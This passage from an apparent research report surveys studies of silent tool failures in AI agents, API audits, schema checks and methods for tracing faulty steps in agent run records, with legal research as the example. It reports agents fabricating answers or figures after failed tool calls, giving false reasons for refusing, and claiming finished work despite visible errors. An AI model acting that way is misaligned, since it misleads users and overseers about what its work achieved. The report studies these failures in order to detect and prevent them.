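Kraishan's models were small or fairly old, so the poor detection of silent failures might not apply to stronger ones. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on both loud and silent faults. Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71%. The table shows how many they completed with faults, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that warned of tool failures and suggested ways to recover.

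| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Loud, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

Silent faults lowered these models' performance far more than loud ones did, even when a single retry would have fixed the problem. Among the open models tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success on tasks without faults, but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery from faults. Newer models may do better than those in this June 2026 test, but the pattern gives little reason to assume that silent faults will stop mattering as models improve.

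### Loud failures with unhelpful messages

Even the newest models can get stuck after a tool call returns an error. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, gave five OpenAI models the same failed calls with different error messages. In one group of tasks, the agent's login had expired. The agent still had the credentials and a login tool, so it could have logged in again and repeated the call.

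When the error message gave only the cause, the five models recovered in 82% of runs on average. When it also included an instruction to run a terminal command, which the agents couldn't do, recovery fell to 45%. The recovery rate of GPT-6 Astra, the largest model, fell from 75% to 6%, and it usually stopped and left the login to the user. When the message named the login tool instead of the terminal command, the five models recovered in 84% of runs.

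The pattern was similar for rate limits. The agents recovered in 6% of runs when the message was "Wait before retrying." and in 88% when it included an instruction to wait a few seconds and the name of the call to repeat. The agents had no clock, so stopping was a reasonable response to the first message. A real service might also have rejected an immediate retry, although it would have worked in this test. The results are therefore better evidence of how literally the agents followed the message than of whether they understood the failure.

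Advice from the agent's own developers can also backfire. In Gupta's main experiment, GPT-4o mini completed 57.4% of tasks when it received a list of unfinished steps and recovery advice, but 65.7% when it was only told to take another turn. The advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked. After hitting a rate limit, the agent often reported the task as incomplete even though it could have tried again.

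### Asking for a check and requiring a measurement

Telling the agent to check its work did not help it catch more silent failures in Kraishan's experiment. Kraishan added a line to the prompt for both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, asking them to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was as expected. They detected 60.6% of silent failures without the line and 59.6% with it.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested an instruction telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. The instruction reduced the overall rate of made-up answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, with most of the reduction coming after explicit errors. It did not help with partial data, where the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it, because the agents did not detect that anything was missing.

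The warning that Zhu and colleagues used worked better, perhaps because it described possible failures and what to do about them. Some of their silent faults, such as a negative stock count, were also easier to recognise than a number that is 30% too high, which may look normal.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave the agent tools that always returned something unusable, such as an empty result or a value replaced by "[REDACTED]". With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash made up an answer, passed on the unusable value or gave a false reason for refusing in 14.1% of runs. A plain instruction to verify the result cut this to 6.5%, and requiring the agent to write a status line, either OK or FAILED, before its answer cut it to 0.9%.

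The status line seems to work because it gives the model an explicit alternative to answering. But none of the test items had a usable result, so the experiment can't show how often the line would make an agent reject good data. The faults were also visible in the tool's response. If a tool returned only four of eight relevant decisions, with no sign that any were missing, an agent could honestly write OK.

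A stricter approach requires the agent to measure its work before it can claim to have finished. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested this in computer-aided design, without breaking any tools, by having agents write code for mechanical parts such as brackets and flanges. It counted a silent failure when the agent claimed to have finished and the part looked valid, but at least one dimension or feature was wrong.

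Four models attempted 13 parts three times each, for a total of 156 attempts per method. In the first method, the model wrote the code once and received no feedback. In the second, it could revise the code after seeing measurements of the part, and the harness accepted a claim of completion only after the model had seen measurements of the final version. A third version gave the same measurements but let the model change the code and claim success without measuring again.

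| Method | Silent failures | Correct parts | Completion claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 22 of 156 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Measurements available, final check optional | 14 of 156 | 64.1% | 67.6% |
| Measurements available, final check required | 5 of 156 | 77.6% | 96.0% |

An agent asked to check its work decides for itself whether to look again and what to look for. It may just reread the work and approve it. The agent can't skip the required measurement, which gives it new information about the finished part. The measurements did not include the correct dimensions or a pass/fail result, so the agent still had to compare them with the specification.

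The fall from 14 silent failures to five could be due to chance (p = 0.056), and the researchers ran some of the optional-check attempts three months later than the others. The improvement in completion claims is much stronger evidence that the rule worked. The specification for one bracket was ambiguous, but the main result holds without it, with silent failures falling from 16 to two of 144 between the first and last methods.

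Requiring an agent to take a measurement does not force it to act on the result. One agent saw that a hole was only half as deep as it should be, mentioned this in its final reply and still claimed to have finished. Agents using this method also read about 13 times as much text as they did with a single attempt.

A legal research product could use a similar rule, rejecting a memo until software had reopened every cited page after the last edit and checked the quotations against it. The software could not check as exactly whether a case supports a claim. A second search would not help either if the search tool left out the same decisions again.

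Developers can also check each result before the agent uses it. Panthi and Abdelfattah built a monitor that learns rules, such as "a price is always positive", from fault-free runs. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor adds a warning and a list of other tools the agent could try. This raised task completion under silent faults from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. A warning without the list brought no measurable gain. Such rules can catch an impossible price, but they would not reveal that a normal-looking list of cases is incomplete.

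### Search tools that report finding nothing

Search tools often return their closest matches even when none of them answers the question. An agent then receives irrelevant passages with no sign that the search has failed. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what happens when the tool returns a refusal instead.

Researchers removed the articles containing the answers to 557 general-knowledge questions from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The model was then supposed to say that the answer was unknown, unless it already knew it. The researchers compared several wordings of the message reporting a failed search. The shortest was the code "NULL_RESULT". A longer version explained that the search had found no reliable results and that the collection might not contain the information. The longest also suggested trying another query or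 answering "unknown".

The table shows how often agents declined to answer. Each figure is an average over the two sets of questions and the models in the column.

| What the agent received | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 24.4% | 1.4% |
| Irrelevant passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% | 1.8% |
| The code alone | 79.5% | 2.8% |
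| The code and an explanation | 83.7% | 3.2% |
| The code, an explanation and a suggestion | 92.5% | 5.9% |
| Irrelevant passages, with a system prompt to answer "unknown" without evidence | 32.3% | 17.3% |

For the three models in the first column, replacing the passages had the largest effect. A warning had little effect while the irrelevant text was still there, but replacing the text with even a bare code made the models decline most of the time. The explanation cut their wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The added suggestion affected Haiku most. On one set of questions, Haiku declined 34.2% of the time with the explanation alone and 69.6% with the suggestion added.

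Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 usually answered from memory. When the tool refused and explained why, they were right on about 39% of the questions and wrong on about 43%, although the automatic marking may have counted some correct answers as wrong. They responded better to an instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) than to the tool's message. A correct answer from memory can be useful for a general knowledge question, but in a legal memo it would still lack a source, and the lawyer might not realise that the search had found nothing.

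The experiment's refusal signal was also perfect, because the researchers knew which answers they had removed. A real search tool has to detect its own failures. With Qwen3-8B searching, a simple detector set to raise few false alarms refused only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A language model used as the detector refused 61% and 71%, but it also refused about 30% of the questions that the collection could answer. For agents that respond to refusals, the main difficulty is therefore determining when the tool should refuse.

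### What injected faults cannot show

Fault injection measures how agents respond to faults, but not how often those faults occur in use. Kraishan assigned 384 runs to each type of fault to make the types easier to compare, not because corrupted results are as common as timeouts.

The share of memos affected depends heavily on how often tools fail silently. Suppose an agent makes 38 tool calls for a memo, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on the trailer question, and each call has the same independent chance of a silent failure. If that chance is one in 100, about 32% of memos will involve at least one silent failure (1 − 0.99³⁸). If it is one in 10,000, about 0.4% will. An injection experiment would give the same detection rate in both cases.

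Researchers also choose which faults to inject, and real tools may fail in other ways. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their monitor on faults based on published incidents, and it detected only 46% of those that fell outside the kinds of rule it had learned.

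## Audits of live tools that fail without an error

Researchers can test whether live services fail silently by sending them requests that contain small mistakes, or by comparing what a service returns with what its database holds. Three audits from 2026 found many silent failures, though in commercial and scientific services rather than legal ones.

A web service's status code for success usually means only that the server received the request and sent back something readable, not that it applied every filter. An agent could therefore get a normal-looking response from a case-law service that ignored a filter it didn't recognise, as in the invented Georgia example, or that searched for a term its database doesn't use and found nothing. The response might also look normal if it contained only the first 100 of 800 decisions, left out the field showing that a higher court reversed one of them,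 or gave a passage without noting that it comes from a dissent.

### Four calls to one people-search service

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe four calls to a commercial service that searches for people by job and employer. They searched for vice presidents each time and changed only how they wrote the job title and the employer's size. The service itself uses "vp" for the job title and "51,200" for a range of 51 to 200 employees.

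| Seniority | Number of employees | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | No filter | 160,884 |

All four calls reported success. The synonym "vice_president" returned nothing, so an agent might conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. When the range contained a hyphen, the service discarded the size filter and returned exactly as many people as it did with no size filter. About 82% of them would not have matched the range. Li and colleagues consider the discarded filter more dangerous than the empty result, because a careful user might question getting no results.

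### Comparing three calls to find a discarded filter

The 160,884 results look suspicious only beside the results of the other calls. Li and colleagues turned this comparison, which earlier researchers had used to test web services, into an automatic procedure called a differential probe. For each filter, it makes one call without the filter, one with a valid value and one with an altered value. It then compares the number of results and the identities of the first five records:

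- If the service rejects the altered value, it has given an honest error.
- If the altered value gives the same results as the valid one, the service understood it.
- If the altered value returns nothing but the valid one returns records, the result is a silent empty.
- If the altered value gives the same results as no filter, the service has silently dropped the filter.
- Any other result is a silent coercion, which means that the service interpreted the value in some other way.

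The alterations imitate mistakes a language model might make, such as writing "latest" for "newest" or using the wrong separator. Because live databases change, the researchers made the unfiltered call twice to see how much the results varied. One count fell from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 between calls.

The probe is inconclusive when a filter's valid value gives the same results as no filter. The filter may make no difference to that search, or the service may always ignore it. The researchers excluded 42 of the 135 filters they probed for this reason, so they may have missed some silent drops.

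### Rules that software can check

Programs send requests to a service through its application programming interface (API). Many APIs come with a schema, a machine-readable description of the parameters they accept. A schema can list permitted values, require a format or set numerical limits, and software can reject any request that breaks these rules. If the documentation states a rule only in prose, the caller has to read and follow it.

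Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any rule that software could check, and 7.5% had a list of permitted values. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one rule appeared only in prose.

Many parameters, such as the text of a search, need no fixed rule, so these figures don't mean that most parameters are dangerous. The researchers' deliberately cautious software found rules stated only in prose for no more than about 2.4% of parameters. But the average description covers 288 parameters, so even a rare problem will affect many descriptions.

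The researchers then ran the probe on live services from 27 companies and scored 219 altered values. The services interpreted 47 correctly. Of the rest, all 111 that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed without one.

The perfect score for machine-readable rules mostly reflects checks by Monid, the company through which the researchers reached the services. Monid gives customers access to many services with one account and checks each request against the schema before passing it on. Its check produced 110 of the 111 errors, so those 110 requests never reached the services. The result shows that software can enforce a rule it can read, but a service called directly might still fail to enforce its own schema.

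The 44 silent failures are better evidence about the services themselves, because those requests passed Monid's check. But they don't show how often the services fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately altered the values and tested only services that cost two cents or less per call. The reported p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹³ treats each call as independent, but more than half of the silent failures in the per-company results came from three companies, so the p-value overstates how certain the difference is.

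All four authors list Monid as an affiliation and disclose this as a competing interest. They argue that the findings reflect badly on the services behind Monid and do not flatter Monid. But Monid checks requests against schemas, so it also benefits from evidence that such checks prevent silent failures. The researchers released their code and an identifier for every call, and the study cost less than $8, so others can check it cheaply.

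Dip and colleagues, who don't have that interest, audited 15 research APIs. Ten ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. When the researchers asked for more records per page than the service allowed, six of the 14 APIs they could test returned fewer without a warning. Three APIs dropped a filter if its value contained a typo.

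### What twelve models told users

Li and colleagues also asked twelve models to carry out ordinary requests with a different people-search service. The documentation for its department filter gives "executive" as the only example, though the filter accepts at least 18 terms. The models guessed other terms, such as "engineering", and all 88 attempts returned no results.

The models did much better with two filters whose documentation listed the accepted terms, failing silently in only 9 of 178 attempts. For example, when asked to find people with a "verified" email address, they used the service's term, "valid", in all 23 attempts.

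In another test, the researchers let the models see the results, search again and answer the user. A separate model classified the answers from the 94 runs in which the last search returned nothing because of the vocabulary. In 41% of these runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without a caveat. One agent answered that "there are no people working in engineering roles at US companies". In 12% of runs, the agent made up a figure, such as 120,000 people working in human resources.

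The agents tried another value in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of these attempts led to a correct search. When searching for information security staff, some agents tried "security", "cybersecurity" or "infosec", but the service's term was "it". One agent looking for engineers removed the filter and got 42,619,384 records.

Most answers included some caution, and the agents did not claim that people were missing when a search returned real records. But a user who reads a caveat still has to work out what went wrong, often without seeing the search. A lawyer who reads that no Georgia decision exists might wrongly tell a court that the question is open.

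The 88 failures all involved one filter on one service, so they do not show how often models make this mistake in general. The researchers tested two more services and recorded no silent empty results in 355 tool calls. One service required language codes such as "en", which the models already knew. The other, which lists cars for sale, described a vehicle's condition as "used or new".

That description led the models to search too broadly for certified pre-owned cars. They searched for "used" cars 23 times out of 23, although the service also accepted "cpo", and got real used cars that were not necessarily certified. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade, because the agent replaced the request with a weaker one. The probe can't detect it, since the search is valid and the service answers it correctly.

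### A one-line fix and its limits

To remedy this, the researchers added the accepted terms to the schema as a list. For the department filter, this reduced silent failures from 88 of 88 attempts to none of 89. Across the language and car services together, it reduced semantic downgrades from 23 of 179 calls to none of 176.

The model can choose from the list, and software can reject any value outside it. The software check is worth having because the models still used a value outside the list in 3 of 395 calls. It also gives more useful error messages. Monid's messages named the faulty parameter and the permitted values, whereas the services' own messages indicated only that the input was invalid.

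But a list cannot add a category that the database lacks. None of the department terms the researchers recovered means engineering, so a model looking for engineers might choose "it" or "product" from the list and get many records for the wrong people. The drop from 88 failures to none therefore shows only that the searches stopped returning empty results. It doesn't show whether the answers were right.

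Listing permitted values also doesn't help if the agent gets the filter's name wrong and the service ignores unknown names. When Li and colleagues sent an undeclared parameter to five services through Monid, four ignored it. A stricter check rejects any parameter not in the API's published list. Dip and colleagues tested this check on nine live APIs after changing one filter name in the documentation given to the agents. Seven models gave wrong counts in 89.8% of runs without the check and 21.0% with it. Most of the remaining errors involved services where the filter goes inside the search text, which the check could not inspect.

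Badly formatted dates led to wrong answers even when the filter's name was correct. The researchers gave agents documentation with the wrong date format for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, which silently ignored the badly formatted dates. Checking parameter names did not help, and every answer was wrong. The researchers then had the harness repeat each search with a different value to see if the count changed. This reduced wrong answers to 20.0% of runs, but only 2.9% of runs gave a correct answer. In the rest, the agent reported that it could not determine the count.

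An agent may also use a bad result after software has flagged it. On simulated services with built-in faults, seven models gave wrong answers in 70.1% of runs when the harness only warned them that a count had failed a check. The rate fell to 1.7% when the harness withheld the count and accepted only verified ones. Again, the agents mostly gave no count instead of finding the right one, but a lawyer can see that a search with no count needs repeating.

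### Where information disappears between a database and an agent

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited biology databases that agents can use through a collection of tools called ToolUniverse. Information passes from the database through its API to a wrapper, which adapts the API for agents, and then to the agent. Singh and colleagues distinguish seven places where a failure can arise.

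| Where the failure arises | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| The database itself | ChIP-Atlas, which covers gene regulation, files a chemically modified protein under the name of the unmodified one |
| The API lacks a whole function | KEGG's website has tools for mapping data onto biological pathways, but its API does not |
| The API provides only part of the information | BiGG Models' API leaves the organism blank for one metabolic model, although the website shows it |
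| The connector lacks a whole function | The AMPSphere API provides overall statistics, but no connector gives agents access to them |
| The connector provides only part of the information | The ClinVar connector omits the field showing which submissions count towards a genetic variant's overall classification |
| The agent cannot use the output | No confirmed cases |
| The agent misinterprets the output | An agent read a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 as a raw count, when it stands for an extremely small statistical value (10⁻⁵⁰) |

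The researchers had a language model list suspected failures after comparing each database's website, documentation, API and bug reports. An agent then ran queries designed to trigger them. Two of the researchers rechecked 198 test cases covering 15 databases and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the connector, together 85% of the total. Missing data or fields were the most common problem.

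A more capable model would not fix most of these failures, because the missing information never reaches it. Even an agent that reads the ClinVar connector's output perfectly cannot tell which submissions count. The audit probably understates the agents' own mistakes, though, because each query focused on one database and a suspected fault. That gave the agent few chances to make the mistakes it might make during a long project. Some of the 91 failures are missing features, and an agent may notice when it has no tool for a job.

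Each of the 198 test cases began with a suspected failure, and the suspicion proved right in 91 of them (46%). This is not the tools' overall failure rate, and Singh and colleagues warn against treating it as typical. They also describe the choice of databases inconsistently, as random in one place and as based on documented problems in another.

To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need a representative sample of the requests people make, because the rate depends on what they ask for. For example, the search in EMDB, a database of molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 of more than 61,000 entries. A scientist who asks for every entry of a common type will get an incomplete list, but one who looks up a single structure will never reach the limit.

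### Applying the probe to a case-law search

Legal databases also have rules that an agent can easily break. Midpage's *SearchFilters*, the documentation for a legal research tool, lists every allowed value for jurisdiction and publication status but gives only examples of court codes, such as "ca9" and "scotus". To filter CourtListener's opinions by court, a program has to use the name "cluster__docket__court", according to Free Law Project's *How do I filter the case law APIs by court?* An agent that hadn't read this page would be unlikely to guess that name.

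CourtListener's API used to return zero results, with no error, for invalid values of some filters. It now returns an error message, according to Free Law Project's *REST API Change Log*. In a 2024 discussion, *Using filters on opinions api endpoint*, a user reported that none of several other filters seemed to affect the results. The reply suggested another way to retrieve the opinion but did not establish the cause.

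A firm could run the differential probe on its own search tool. In this invented example, the firm searches twice, without filters, for decisions about damage to stored cars and gets 4,812 results each time.

| Filter | Valid value | Results | Altered value | Results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | ga | 38 | Supreme Court of Georgia | 0 | Silent empty |
| Date range | 2015-01-01 to 2020-12-31 | 640 | 01/01/2015 to 12/31/2020 | 4,812 | Silent drop |
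| Date range | 2015-01-01 to 2020-12-31 | 640 | 2015-2020 | 97 | Silent coercion, because the tool searched only 2015 |
| Jurisdiction | Georgia | 212 | GA | 212 | Understood, if the first five decisions also match |

The firm's developers could then convert court names into codes and reject dates in any other format before a search runs. Dip and colleagues' count check would provide further evidence. The 38 decisions from Georgia's highest court and the decisions from all other courts should add up to 4,812. If the tool ignored the court filter, each search would return 4,812 decisions and the sum would be double that.

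Free Law Project's *Query Refinement* describes the features needed for this check on many CourtListener APIs, including filters that exclude a value and requests that return only a count. It does not apply to the main search API, so a firm would have to adapt the check to that API's filters.

The probe works poorly on small sets of results. If a search finds only five decisions and all are from Georgia, a working Georgia filter will change nothing. Approximate counts can also make the probe's results wrong. According to Free Law Project's *Legal Search API*, counts of federal court dockets can be off by 6% when there are more than 2,000 results.

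Some omissions affect all three calls equally, so comparing the calls does not reveal them. CourtListener's case-law search covers only published opinions unless the user asks for others. CourtListener documents this default, but an agent that missed it could report that no decision exists when the database holds an unpublished one. A connector can also hide search options. Pipeworx's *search_opinions*, a third-party connector to CourtListener, accepts a start date but no end date, so an agent that needs decisions from a fixed period would have to remove the later ones itself.

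### The lack of audits of legal connectors

No published audit appears to measure how often legal research connectors fail silently, so the evidence comes from other fields. That evidence is a good reason to test legal tools, but not to assume that they fail at similar rates. LawSites' *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic released more than 20 connectors for legal products in May 2026. Anthropic's directory entry for one of them, *Midpage Legal Research*, warns that the company cannot verify that connectors will work as intended or stay the same.

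The closest published test, *LLM within MCP Matters* (Choi, 2026), ran 54,000 trials with 24 models on a working legal information service. The service's instructions already contained some of the data the models needed. Without a search tool, 23 of the models used this data at least 98% of the time. When a search tool was available, nine of them used the data less than 15% of the time. The test shows that a model may ignore information a connector has already supplied, but it did not measure whether the searches were complete.

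In CBA National's *A breakthrough in legal research*, a lawyer informally compared Claude Cowork, searching the Canadian database CanLII, with Lexis's Protégé. Each missed cases that the other found, and the lawyer could not tell why. The gaps could have come from a silent failure or from differences in coverage, search terms or rankings, which are hard to tell apart without an audit.

Some products also give outsiders little to compare. Thomson Reuters describes how Claude can send CoCounsel a research request on California law and receive a finished memo with citations. A firm could change the jurisdiction and compare the memos, but differences in wording or cited authorities would not show whether CoCounsel had failed to apply a filter. To check, the firm would need the searches behind each memo and the number of results they returned.

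## Reconstructing how an agent reached its answer

The searches behind a memo matter even when its conclusion is right, because the agent may have reached it by luck, as in the invented Georgia memo.

### Correct answers with errors behind them

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts how often legal agents reach correct answers through faulty work. Its 3,414 test items on Chinese law come from existing benchmarks and recent national judicial examinations. A model judge reads the agent's whole trajectory and looks for 27 types of error. Nineteen are substantive (mistakes about the law or the facts), and eight are procedural (mistakes in planning, memory or tool use). The table shows five of the 27.

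| Error | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplied citation | Substantive | Citing Article 1062 of the Civil Code on a married couple's joint debts, when it covers their joint property |
| Wrong paragraph | Substantive | Citing the second paragraph of Article 142 instead of the first |
| Premature conclusion | Procedural | Choosing a criminal charge before reading all the facts, then citing only statutes that support it |
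| Quotation out of context | Procedural | Quoting a rule on loan contracts without the words that limit it to loans "between natural persons" |
| Misread tool output | Procedural | Reading only the first of five relevant statutes that a search returned |

The researchers tested 18 configurations: five models in each of three agent frameworks, and three smaller models trained for legal research. Among runs that correctly answered a question with a fixed answer, on average 68% contained at least one substantive error and 37% contained at least one procedural error.

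The substantive rate stayed between 61% and 78% whatever the model or framework. The procedural rate ranged from 7% to 85%, so a developer could probably avoid many procedural errors by changing the model or framework. Errors also tended to occur together. A wrong route of appeal was 2.8 times as common in runs with a wrong deadline as in runs overall, so a reviewer who finds one has good reason to look for the other.

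The 68% is probably too high for ordinary legal questions. Six models had attempted each fixed-answer question four times, and the researchers kept only the questions that the models got wrong in all 24 attempts. Many of the source questions were multiple choice, and lucky guesses will make up a larger share of the correct answers on questions this hard than on ordinary ones.

The model judge also adds uncertainty. It agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of its decisions, but a run counts as faulty if the judge finds even one of up to 19 types of substantive error. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of its checks on flawless runs, and its mistakes were independent, it would find at least one error in 62% of the runs where all 19 checks applied (1 − 0.95¹⁹). False alarms are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the judge flagged 26% to 36% of the applicable substantive error types across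 all runs, including those with wrong answers. That is far more than the 5% assumed here. The judge may also have counted some errors that the agent corrected before answering.

Finally, the test covers only Chinese law. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their list may miss errors specific to other legal systems, such as confusing binding with persuasive precedent, the mistake in the Georgia memo. The study is good evidence that correct answers can hide many errors, but it does not show how often this happens in American or English legal work.

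### What a run record needs to contain

A run record is the saved trajectory plus details of the system and documents behind it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs with unusually full records. Each record includes the task, the system's design, and every agent's instructions and tools. For each step, it also includes the full text the agent received, what the agent wrote, and the name, arguments, response and status of any tool call.

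Legal work needs a few more items, because documents change and people edit drafts. This table applies the list to the Georgia example.

| Item in the record | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|
| The lawyer's request and the agent's standing instructions | Whether the lawyer asked for Georgia authority |
| Versions of the model, harness and tools | Whether a later run uses the same system |
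| Each tool call with its exact arguments | Whether the agent misspelled the filter |
| The raw response to each call | Whether the tool applied the filter, and what the agent could have noticed |
| A copy or version number of each document | Whether the cited passage had the same wording on that day |
| The date and time of each step | Whether the search came before a change in the law or the database |
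| Human edits to the draft | Whether the agent or a lawyer wrote the unsupported sentence |

A tool's raw response matters because an agent's summary of it leaves out whatever the agent failed to notice. A list of cited sources, such as CoCoBench's citation record, leaves out searches that wrongly returned no results. Evaluators need a record even when trajectory consistency is high, because an agent can misspell the same filter in every run.

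The model's name may not be enough to identify the system. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) tested agents that extract figures from electronics datasheets. Partway through the study, a change to the software hosting one model stopped it from making proper tool calls when the expected answer had a long, complex format. Every request was still marked successful, so the fault was visible only in the log of calls.

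Chen and colleagues measured how much an incomplete record hinders the search for the step where a run went wrong. They gave an agent the correct answer and the record of a failed run, and asked it to find that step. With the full record, it found the exact step in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% without the text that each agent had received, and to 17% when the details of the system were also missing. They also examined the 184 failed runs in Who&When, an older collection that records only what the agents wrote. They concluded that in at least 21% of those runs, a developer could not reliably identify the faulty step.

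### Tracing a claim back to a search

With a full record, an investigator can rebuild the decision chain by working backwards from the memo. The invented Georgia memo states that a Georgia repair shop must pay if it failed to take reasonable care, and it cites *Dunmore*. The investigator opens the saved copy of *Dunmore* and finds that the passage gives this rule as the law of Kansas.

Next, the investigator looks for the tool call that supplied the case. The agent opened *Dunmore* because it was the top result of a search. The agent had tried to limit that search to Georgia courts but misspelled the filter. The raw response lists decisions from many states, so the tool ignored the filter, and the agent didn't notice that the top result came from the wrong state. It did not fall back on Kansas after finding no Georgia decisions.

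The investigator can then correct the spelling and run the agent again from that point. If the new memo cites Georgia decisions, the misspelling likely explains why the first one did not.

Studies differ on which step to call the faulty one. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest step that introduces a decisive error the agent never repairs. In the Georgia run, that is the misspelled search. Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure becomes inevitable. If the system had a second agent responsible for checking jurisdictions, they would choose its missed check, because the run could have recovered until then. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also distinguishes the earliest deviation that led to a failure from the step whose correction would have avoided it. A developer can use both steps by correcting the documentation that misspelled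 the filter and strengthening the check that should have caught the error.

These definitions all start from a failed run, but the Georgia memo reached the right conclusion. A corrected run would reach the same conclusion, so a method that compared only final answers would find no faulty step. To find faulty steps behind a correct answer, the firm needs a stricter definition of success, such as requiring the memo to cite Georgia authority for every claim about Georgia law.

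### How often automated methods find the faulty step

A person may need a long time to read a record of 150 steps, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the faulty step. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 693 runs, 443 of which ended in a plausible but wrong answer. For *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 486 failed runs in customer service and coding. LongRCA Bench (Zhang and colleagues) contains 1,140 failed runs on tasks such as travel planning, web browsing and coding.

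The table shows how often the best method found the exact step without knowing the correct answer to the task.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Average steps | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, AgentHallu | 443 | 7.6 | 42.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, TraceElephant | 220 | Not reported | 27.6% |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | 400 | 29.3 | 52.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | 86 | 119.7 | 24.4% |
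| Zhang and colleagues, LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156.3 | 24.1% |

The benchmarks differ in tasks, models and labelling rules, so run length does not explain all the differences between rows. But within AgentHallu, GPT-5 also did worse on longer runs, finding the faulty step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of runs with eleven or more. Its overall score rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it received each run one step at a time, though this used more than three times as much text.

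Mistakes in using tools, which include wrong arguments such as a misspelled filter, were the hardest to find in AgentHallu. On average, five commercial models identified the step where the mistake occurred in only 11.6% of these cases, compared with 54.9% for reasoning errors. An automated investigator may therefore be weakest on the kind of mistake that led to the Georgia memo. Current models might do better on ordinary runs, because the tested models date from 2025 and Liu and colleagues removed runs on which four model judges fully agreed.

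Newer models have improved results on long runs, but not by much. On a 200-run sample from LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues scored 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. An approximate answer can still save time by giving an investigator a reasonable place to start reading. On the full benchmark, their method came within five steps of the labelled step in 37.4% of runs.

People often disagree about which step was faulty too. When two people independently labelled the same run in LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts settled the disagreements and removed unclear cases, but a model that disagrees with the final label may still have found a real error.

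In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 29 runs from Who&When and doubted the label in 14. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. In one doubtful run, the agents made four attempts at a task, each with its own plan. On the second attempt, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made mistakes, and the other attempts went wrong in different ways, so no single step explains the failure.

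High scores for locating an agent's error can also be misleading. To build Who&When Pro, researchers inserted an error into each run, so they knew where it was. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that one agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in nearly every run. Always choosing the last step that contained reasoning was therefore correct 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% by reading the runs. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added harmless reasoning after the error.

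Simple rules can also find the faulty step in natural failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always choosing the last step was right for 88% of a small model's failed airline runs and 96% of its failed retail runs. A vendor that advertises a high score for finding faulty steps should therefore also report how well such rules do on the same runs.

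### Testing a suspected step by replaying the run

Replay tests a suspicion about a step by running the agent again from that point. This is fairly practical in software development because a programmer can restore the original files. *VERSE* (2026), for example, starts each replay from a fresh copy of the project at its original version. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, repeated the recorded commands and compared every result with the original. They reproduced 70 of 94 runs exactly, and the rest produced values that changed each time.

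Legal research is harder to replay because a firm usually can't restore a vendor's database to an earlier date. If the record includes the database's raw responses, software can give the agent the same results up to the suspected step. Any new search after that step will use the current database, so a different memo could be due to the correction or to new material.

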